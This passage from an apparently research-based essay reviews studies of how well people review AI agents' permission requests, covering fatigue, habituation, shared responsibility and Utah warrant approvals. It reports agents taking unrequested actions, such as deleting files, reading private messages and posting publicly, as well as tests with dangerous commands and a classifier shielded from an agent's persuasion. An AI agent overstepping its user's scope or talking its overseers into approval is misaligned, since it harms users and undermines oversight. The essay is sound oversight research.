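*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports the clearest improvement of this kind. In its third study, 450 people answered puzzles from an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test. They could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to be right on some questions and wrong on others. One group earned 20 cents and an entry into a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The other group received no bonuses or feedback.

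When participants without bonuses or feedback consulted the chatbot, they followed 88% of its right advice and 80% of its wrong advice, a gap of about 8 points. The other group followed 92% and 58%, a gap of about 35 points. These percentages cover only the questions on which people chose to consult the chatbot, and the two groups may have consulted it on different questions. Still, the pattern is strong evidence that the second group was better at telling right advice from wrong.

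It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the money, because feedback alone could have taught people that the chatbot made mistakes. On a question they answered without AI, 64% of the group with bonuses and feedback were correct, compared with 42% of the other group. This 22-point difference is about twice the improvement that Enke and colleagues obtained on similar puzzles with stakes of a month's income. The participants and procedures differed, but the comparison suggests that much of the improvement came from the feedback, which participants received within seconds. Most approvers do not learn so quickly whether they were right.

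Even with bonuses and feedback, participants still did worse when the chatbot was set to be wrong, answering 46% of questions correctly compared with 64% without it.

In Marcoccia and colleagues' film quizzes, people who stood to gain or lose ten cents relied less on AI and were more often correct. In two experiments where advice was optional, participants with money at stake requested it for an average of 4.9 and 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.4 and 5.3 when nothing was at stake. The share of correct answers was 17% with money at stake and 10% without in the first experiment, and 16% and 11% in the second. When advice appeared automatically, the shares were 14% and 7%.

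In two of these three experiments, money made no difference to the accuracy of people without AI. Money therefore probably helped mainly by getting people to rely less on the AI's advice. But that advice was almost always wrong, so distrusting all of it was a good policy, and we cannot tell from these experiments whether people would have rejected good advice just as readily. Participants could find the errors only by remembering the film or looking elsewhere, and the researchers did not record whether they looked.

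A larger bonus had less effect in a more realistic task. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini. Some worked alone, while others saw material from an AI fact-checking assistant. The researchers offered some participants a bonus equal to an hour's pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. They analysed the sentences on which the assistant was least confident, where it was right only about 60% of the time.

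The bonus did not significantly change overall accuracy. People working alone scored 67.3% without it and 68.9% with it. Those who saw the assistant's search results and selected quotations, but not its verdict, scored 73.3% without the bonus and 72.4% with it. When the assistant also gave its reasoning and verdict, accuracy was slightly lower with the bonus.

On the sentences that the assistant had misjudged, people working alone scored 67% with a bonus worth an hour's pay and 61% without it, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. Among people offered the bonus, those who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict still followed wrong verdicts and did much worse on these sentences than those working alone.

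The bonus may have been poorly designed. A typical participant was right about 70% of the time, so someone who doubted they could reach 80% had little reason to try harder. Participants should have been able to detect most of the errors by searching the web. As in the maze experiments, changing what people saw seems to have helped more than paying them. Seeing the evidence but not the verdict raised accuracy by six percentage points over working alone when there was no bonus, but the advantage was smaller and no longer significant when there was one.

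In Johnson's experiment on an invented bone disease, people accepted more wrong advice when the stakes were higher. Acceptance of right advice did not clearly differ between the groups, so there is no sign that higher stakes made people better at telling right advice from wrong. The danger to patients was imaginary, but participants believed that part of their own bonus was at risk, though Johnson eventually paid everyone the full £4.50. The median participant in both groups gave the diagnoses the highest possible rating for importance, so the more serious description may not have made the task feel more important.

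| Experiment | Stakes | Could people find the errors? | Acceptance of right advice | Acceptance of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | Real, 1 or 50 cents a maze | Yes, by tracing the route | Not reported | Fell |
| Shaw and Nave | Real, 20 cents and a lottery entry an answer, with feedback | Yes, by working out the puzzle | Rose | Fell |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Real, 10 cents gained or lost an answer | Only from memory or another source | Hardly any right advice | Fell |
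| Jain and colleagues | Real, an hour's pay | Often, by searching the web | No clear change | No clear change |
| Johnson | Imaginary patients and a bonus apparently at risk | With difficulty | No clear change | Rose |

Jain and colleagues' results show that higher stakes may not help even when people are able to find an error. The payment schemes also differed so much that it is hard to say why some worked and others didn't. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), which examines how researchers pay participants in studies of AI-assisted decisions, notes that few studies discuss how incentives might affect their results. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) similarly criticises research on reliance for concentrating on the AI system or the person and neglecting the incentives around them, such as those in organisations.

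The participants in these experiments were also answering questions, not approving an AI agent's actions. Someone who rejects a suggested exit from a maze still has to find the right one, so being sceptical takes work, whereas an approver can usually refuse a request without solving anything. If the stakes rise and checking is difficult, refusing may be the easiest way to feel safe, and it does not require telling good requests from bad ones.

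## Repeated approvals: fatigue, trust and shared responsibility

In most persuasion experiments, people judge a single message and have little else to do. An approver may receive 200 requests in a shift, nearly all of them harmless, while doing other work and knowing that colleagues or software will also check them. High stakes might make this person read the first request closely, but the classic experiments cannot show whether they would still read the 150th that way.

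### Distraction and shared responsibility

In the elaboration likelihood model, distraction reduces people's ability to think about a message, however much they care. Petty, Wells and Brock (1976), in *Distraction Can Enhance or Reduce Yielding to Propaganda*, had students listen to a case for higher tuition fees while recording where Xs flashed on a screen. Distraction made the students agree more with weak arguments and less with strong ones, so they became less sensitive to argument quality rather than more gullible in general. Recording the Xs seems to have disrupted both objections and favourable thoughts.

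A distracted approver is therefore likely to approve more bad requests and reject more good ones. The students could not pause the recording, but an approver can often put other work aside if a request seems important enough. People who supervise an AI agent may find this harder. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that they are trying to do their own work with the agent while also judging whether its steps are safe. A permission prompt interrupts that work, and approving is the quickest way to return to it.

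Sharing the job with other reviewers can reduce motivation. In *The Effects of Group Diffusion of Cognitive Effort on Attitudes*, Petty, Harkins and Williams (1980) asked students to evaluate an editorial. Some believed they were solely responsible, and others that they were one of ten evaluators. Those who shared the responsibility were less favourable to strong arguments and more favourable to very weak ones, apparently because they put less thought into the evaluation.

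This matters for organisations that require two signatures for a dangerous action. Suppose one reviewer catches 60% of harmful requests. Two equally careful reviewers whose mistakes are unrelated would catch 84%. But if each relaxes because the other is there, and catches only 35%, the pair would catch about 58%, slightly fewer than one careful reviewer alone. The second signature helps only if each reviewer still catches at least 37%.

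The students in the 1980 experiment shared the work with other people. An approver who knows that software has already screened a request might relax in the same way, or might read more closely because the software has singled the request out.

### Three reasons for checking less over time

Approvers may also check less as requests accumulate. Fatigue, habituation and justified trust can all raise the approval rate, but they should differ in other ways.

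| Explanation | Why checking declines | After a night's rest | When an unusual request arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | The approver has used up mental effort that day | Checking recovers | The approver is still tired and may miss it |
| Habituation | The approver has seen many similar prompts | Checking recovers partly at best | Checking recovers if the prompt looks different |
| Justified trust | Similar requests have nearly always been sound | Checking stays low | Checking increases, because the record does not cover it |

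Breaks should help a tired approver but would probably do little for one who has learned to click without looking. Justified trust doesn't need correcting, as long as the approver notices when the system has no track record with the kind of request it is making. In a small study reported in *When Should Users Check?* (2025), for example, participants were content with less frequent confirmation when an AI agent was accurate.

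Most research on habituation concerns computer warnings. According to *Safety Nudges* (2026), people who see repeated security warnings can pay less and less attention to them and follow them less often. The blog tianpan.co (2026) cites a 2013 study by Akhawe and Felt, *Alice in Warningland*, in which people clicked through 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections. In the same study, they clicked through only about a third of Firefox's equivalent warnings, and less than a quarter of either browser's warnings about malware and fraudulent sites. The design of the warning and the kind of danger apparently mattered too, so people had not simply stopped reading warnings. People also have good reason to ignore a warning that is usually a false alarm.

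Doctors also override many of the alerts that prescribing software shows them. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found override rates between 49% and 96%. *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System* (Ancker and colleagues, 2017) investigated why. Clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder during a patient's visit. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats. Simple habituation would predict that clinicians become less responsive to a newly introduced alert over time, but they did not. The number of alerts and how many were repeats seem to have mattered more than how long the clinicians had been seeing them.

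### Whether judgement tires during the day

Maier, Powell and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners’ Prescribing Decisions*, describe decision fatigue as a gradual shift towards decisions that take less mental effort when people make decisions over a long period. The best-known evidence comes from parole hearings in Israel. In *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) reported that the share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at its end, then returned to about 65% after a meal break.

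Weinshall-Margel and Shapard replied the same year that the cases did not come up in random order. The board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and prisoners without a lawyer, who were less likely to win parole, usually went last. Glöckner (2016) added in *The Irrational Hungry Judge Effect Revisited* that favourable rulings took longer, so judges who avoided starting a long case just before a break would produce part of the pattern even if they never got tired. These objections make the size of the original effect hard to believe, though they do not prove that fatigue had no effect.

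Other studies have reported similar patterns in medicine and finance. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* cites research in which doctors prescribed more antibiotics as their shifts went on, and more opioids for back pain late in the day. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles, including an analysis of 605,835 earnings forecasts in which financial analysts were less accurate when they had already issued many forecasts that day. But patients who come in late may differ from those who come in early, and analysts may issue many forecasts on days when companies are harder to predict.

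In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) argue that most earlier evidence has weaknesses of this kind. Researchers usually looked for patterns in existing records without registering their predictions in advance. Andersson and colleagues tested for decision fatigue in the medical judgements of staff at a national telephone advice service and found no evidence of it. Their result counts heavily against the idea that all decisions get worse over a working day. It is less relevant to an approver with a screen full of similar prompts, because each caller describes a new problem and waits for an answer.

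The theory predicts that fatigue shifts people towards whichever answer takes less effort, which is not always approval. The tired judges in the parole study were supposedly refusing requests, while the tired doctors were granting them. Approval is usually easier if it takes one click and a refusal requires an explanation. An organisation could reverse this by making refusal the default, but tired approvers would then block sound requests without reading them.

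### Search warrants in Utah

Judges who approve search warrants do much the same job as an approver of high-stakes actions. A police officer submits an affidavit (a sworn statement of reasons), and a judge decides whether it justifies an intrusion that can be violent and usually affects someone the judge doesn't know. De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025), in *Unwarranted Warrants?*, studied 33,465 applications that police in Utah submitted electronically between March 2017 and January 2020. The system recorded when the judge opened and decided each application.

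Judges approved 93% of applications on first submission and 98% eventually, excluding those that officers withdrew. The median review took 3 minutes 3 seconds, and about one in ten took a minute or less. De Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that judges skimmed or did not read in full at least half of the affidavits they approved.

The Utah Judiciary disagrees with the researchers' conclusions. It says in KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026) that it told the researchers about errors in their data almost a year before publication, and that judges spend an average of about 12 minutes on each warrant. Part of the disagreement is about which average to use. After the researchers removed 17 extreme cases, their mean was 9 minutes 3 seconds, three times their median, because a few very long reviews raised the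 mean. Some of those reviews may be files that a judge opened and then left. The median is therefore a better guide to the typical review.

An approval rate of 93%, like the 97% for Claude Code's permission prompts, does not by itself show poor review. De Figueiredo and colleagues acknowledge that the rate could be high because officers rarely submit applications that fall short of the legal standard, or because judges miss the ones that do. Approval rates are a poor measure of review quality when bad requests are rare. If one request in 200 is harmful, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.5% of requests, only half a percentage point less than someone who approves everything without reading it.

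The review times are more informative. A typical approved affidavit was 979 words long, which would take an adult about four minutes to read at an average speed. Judges told the researchers that they could safely skip some passages, such as standard wording and the officer's qualifications. The factual part of a typical affidavit was only 465 words and would take about two minutes to read, less than the median approval time of 2 minutes 50 seconds. But many approvals were too quick for a judge to have read even the facts, and review time was almost uncorrelated with the length of the facts (0.066). Once the researchers controlled for other differences between warrants and judges, longer affidavits did take longer to review, by about one second for every ten extra words.

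If higher stakes make judges read more carefully, they should read more slowly when the suspected crime is more serious. The table uses the researchers' medians for approved warrants that concerned a single type of crime. The last column divides length by time to give a rough estimate of reading speed.

| Suspected crime | Warrants | Median length (words) | Median time | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
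| Motor vehicle | 6,246 | 659 | 1:58 | 335 |
| Property | 593 | 1,149 | 3:22 | 341 |
| Violent | 702 | 1,190 | 3:17 | 362 |
| Vice or morals | 968 | 1,416 | 3:49 | 371 |

Judges spent longer on requests involving violent crimes than on those involving motor vehicle offences, but the extra time was about what the longer affidavits required, so there is no sign here that they read the more serious requests more slowly. The comparison is imperfect because affidavits for routine blood tests of drivers contain a lot of repeated wording that a judge could skip. It also compares the seriousness of crimes, which differs from the harm a mistaken search would cause.

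Judges took a median of 6 minutes 54 seconds to deny an application, much longer than they took to approve one. De Figueiredo and colleagues take this as a sign that judges expect to approve and finish quickly if everything looks normal. In the heuristic-systematic model's terms, the judge starts out confident enough, and something odd in the affidavit creates a gap between the judge's actual and desired confidence. But judges also have to give a reason when they deny an application, and writing it presumably accounts for some of the extra time.

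Judges were about 13 seconds quicker for each year they had served. Expertise or habituation could explain this. Judges within a single district also disagreed, with some approving nearly every application and others less than 80%. Their caseloads should have been similar in the long run, although several police officers admitted waiting for a more favourable judge to come on duty.

The best evidence of actual mistakes comes from the researchers' own reading of a random sample of 231 approved warrants and another 40 that judges had approved within a minute. Most met the standard, but several did not. One judge took 39 seconds to approve a warrant for "a rose gold iPhone" that did not identify the phone's owner, so as written it covered anyone's. Another spent 46 seconds on nearly 2,700 words of dense factual argument, too little time for anyone to weigh its quality, before approving a night-time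 raid in which police could enter without knocking.

The warrants also provide a rough test of shared responsibility, because a government lawyer had checked some applications before the judge saw them. If judges relaxed when someone else had already checked an application, they should have reviewed these ones faster. Among approved warrants, the lawyer's review made no significant difference to the time judges spent. When the researchers included denied and withdrawn applications, judges spent nearly two minutes longer on those that a lawyer had checked. These results do not reproduce that of the 1980 experiment, but De Figueiredo and colleagues suspect that lawyers become involved in the more complicated cases, which could hide any relaxation.

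### Approving an AI agent's actions

In the largest test of permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already seen 50 or more prompts. Fatigue or habituation could explain this decline, and the experiment cannot separate them. Trust may also have contributed, since the earlier prompts had been ordinary. But more than four in five testers who saw the command early still approved it, so most of the failure did not depend on a long run of prompts.

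The testers may have been unusually careless because the code was not theirs. If personal relevance works as the persuasion models suggest, developers should read more closely when a command could delete their own work. Anthropic, which was studying its own product, also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions manually, and in 2.4% of those where an automated check replaced the prompts. Users chose which mode to use, so other differences between the sessions could explain the gap.

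Claude Code's users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans it presents before starting work. They may reject a plan only because they want a different design, but these rejections still show that the same people are willing to disagree with the agent when a request is rarer, covers more of the work and concerns something they have views about.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people outside the software industry also distinguished between requests. The 113 participants supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of emails and travel. Eleven of its 18 actions served the day's stated goals, and seven went beyond them. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved about 94% of those that served the goals and 40% of the others. They spent an average of about eight seconds on each decision.

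These participants took some account of what an action would do. Thirty of the 34 approved an unrequested phone call to the airport, but only seven approved an unrequested public post saying that the user was travelling. Eleven or twelve approved each of the other five unrequested actions, which ranged from buying $12 of travel insurance to permanently deleting a document and reading private messages, so approval did not closely track how much harm an action could do. The low approval rate for the public post may also reflect a general dislike of such posts rather than closer reading.

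Software practitioners describe similar preferences. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), they were most willing to grant limited, low-risk permissions, and 22.4% of those surveyed refused to give any blanket permission. These preferences don't show how they would handle the extra requests. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* actually oversaw an agent. They ran tests and inspected its output, but never obtained the piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about as confident on tasks where they usually missed the defect as on tasks where they usually found it.

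Many users eventually stop answering prompts. According to Anthropic figures reported by Blockchain News, new Claude Code users approve all actions automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests in its report, reposted by The Greek Courier as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that users steadily build trust, but notes that some may just be changing a default setting they never wanted.

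*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) interprets the rise in interruptions as a sign that oversight changes form with experience rather than disappearing. This is plausible, since someone who watches an agent and steps in when it goes wrong may supervise it better than someone who clicks through every prompt. But people who no longer see prompts can stop an action only by interrupting, so interruptions would rise somewhat even if they paid no more attention than before. Neither figure measures how many harmful actions experienced users catch.

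Watching an agent also works only if the user has time to intervene. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and attributed 105 partly to failures of user review. In 80 of these, the user had told the agent to proceed without asking, sometimes to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the user saw a prompt that gave the command but didn't explain what it would do to their files. These reports include only cases that went wrong, so they don't show how often automatic approval does harm.

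### Asking less often

The obvious remedy is to show people fewer prompts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system that asks a person to approve five hundred actions a day can be less safe than one that asks them to approve five, because routine requests use up the attention needed for a dangerous one.

The refusal rates in Anthropic's experiment illustrate the trade-off. Suppose an agent makes 500 requests a day, five of them harmful. An approver who reviews them all and catches 5% of the harmful ones will stop one every four days on average. If a filter reduces the queue to 50 requests but lets one of the five harmful actions go ahead unseen, an approver who catches 17% of the other four will stop about two every three days. On these assumptions, the filter is worth using as long as it sends the approver at least 30% of the harmful requests. But more than four harmful actions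 a day still go ahead, which would be intolerable if any of them could kill someone.

Yan's experiment tested whether fewer prompts help. For 44 participants, an AI model approved eight of the harmless actions and sent them the other ten to decide, including all seven unrequested actions, which went beyond the day's goals. They approved 46% of those seven, no better than the 40% among people who saw every action. Another 35 participants set their own rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts but approved 67% of the unrequested actions that reached them.

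The rules did little to settle decisions in advance, because participants chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140. It is unclear why they then approved so much. Writing the rules may have made them feel protected, much as sharing a task with other reviewers might. They also saw an unrequested action only if they had not already banned or allowed that kind, so the approval rates compare slightly different sets of decisions. The experiment shows that a shorter queue is not enough to make people read carefully, but 18 prompts are probably too few to tire or habituate anyone, so a filter might still help someone who faces hundreds.

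### Automatic checks and clearer prompts

Anthropic responded by letting an AI classifier make most of the decisions. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers, including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers stopped only six that the classifier would have allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. A more attentive reviewer might have stopped more of the commands the classifier missed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

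The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. When the developers included the explanations and the results of earlier commands, the classifier did worse on their test of such actions. Human approvers might also do better in some cases if they judged the action before reading the argument for it, but they would have less information, and no experiment here tested this on people. Anthropic still recommends that users review changes to important live systems themselves.

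A person who does review an action needs to be able to see what is wrong with it. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient and the tool are acceptable, but the agent built the file from the full invoices. An approver cannot tell this from the request, however carefully they read it.

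Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers one of four kinds of prompt. The first briefly described the agent's next action, and the second added the exact details. The third also included the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth presented the same facts as the log, but combined the relevant ones into a statement of what the action would do, such as sending the auditor a file made from the full invoices. Each volunteer judged six safe and six unsafe requests. The gap in the table is the approval rate for safe requests minus the rate for unsafe ones.

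| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Gap | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 36.7 points | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 46.7 points | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 55.0 points | 38.6 seconds |
| Statement of consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 61.7 points | 33.2 seconds |

The fuller prompts reduced approval of unsafe requests much more than approval of safe ones, so they did not just make people more cautious. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. People approved fewer unsafe requests with the statement of consequences than with the log, by an adjusted 7.9 percentage points. The 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the statement may have been no better than the log. When a violation depended on a chain of earlier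 steps, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with either prompt.

A summary can also make people overconfident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people missed small but important errors in long records of an agent's steps. Hossain and colleagues report that the interface designed to fix this helped people find errors faster but also increased their false confidence. In Hossain and colleagues' own study, people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the statement of consequences than with the log.

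The volunteers made only 12 decisions each, and half of the requests were unsafe. Someone who sees one unsafe request in 200 has far less reason to keep looking. The fuller prompt also takes about twice as long as the brief description. At 33 seconds each, 200 requests a day would take nearly two hours. An organisation that wants approvers to read this closely will probably have to reduce the number of requests as well.
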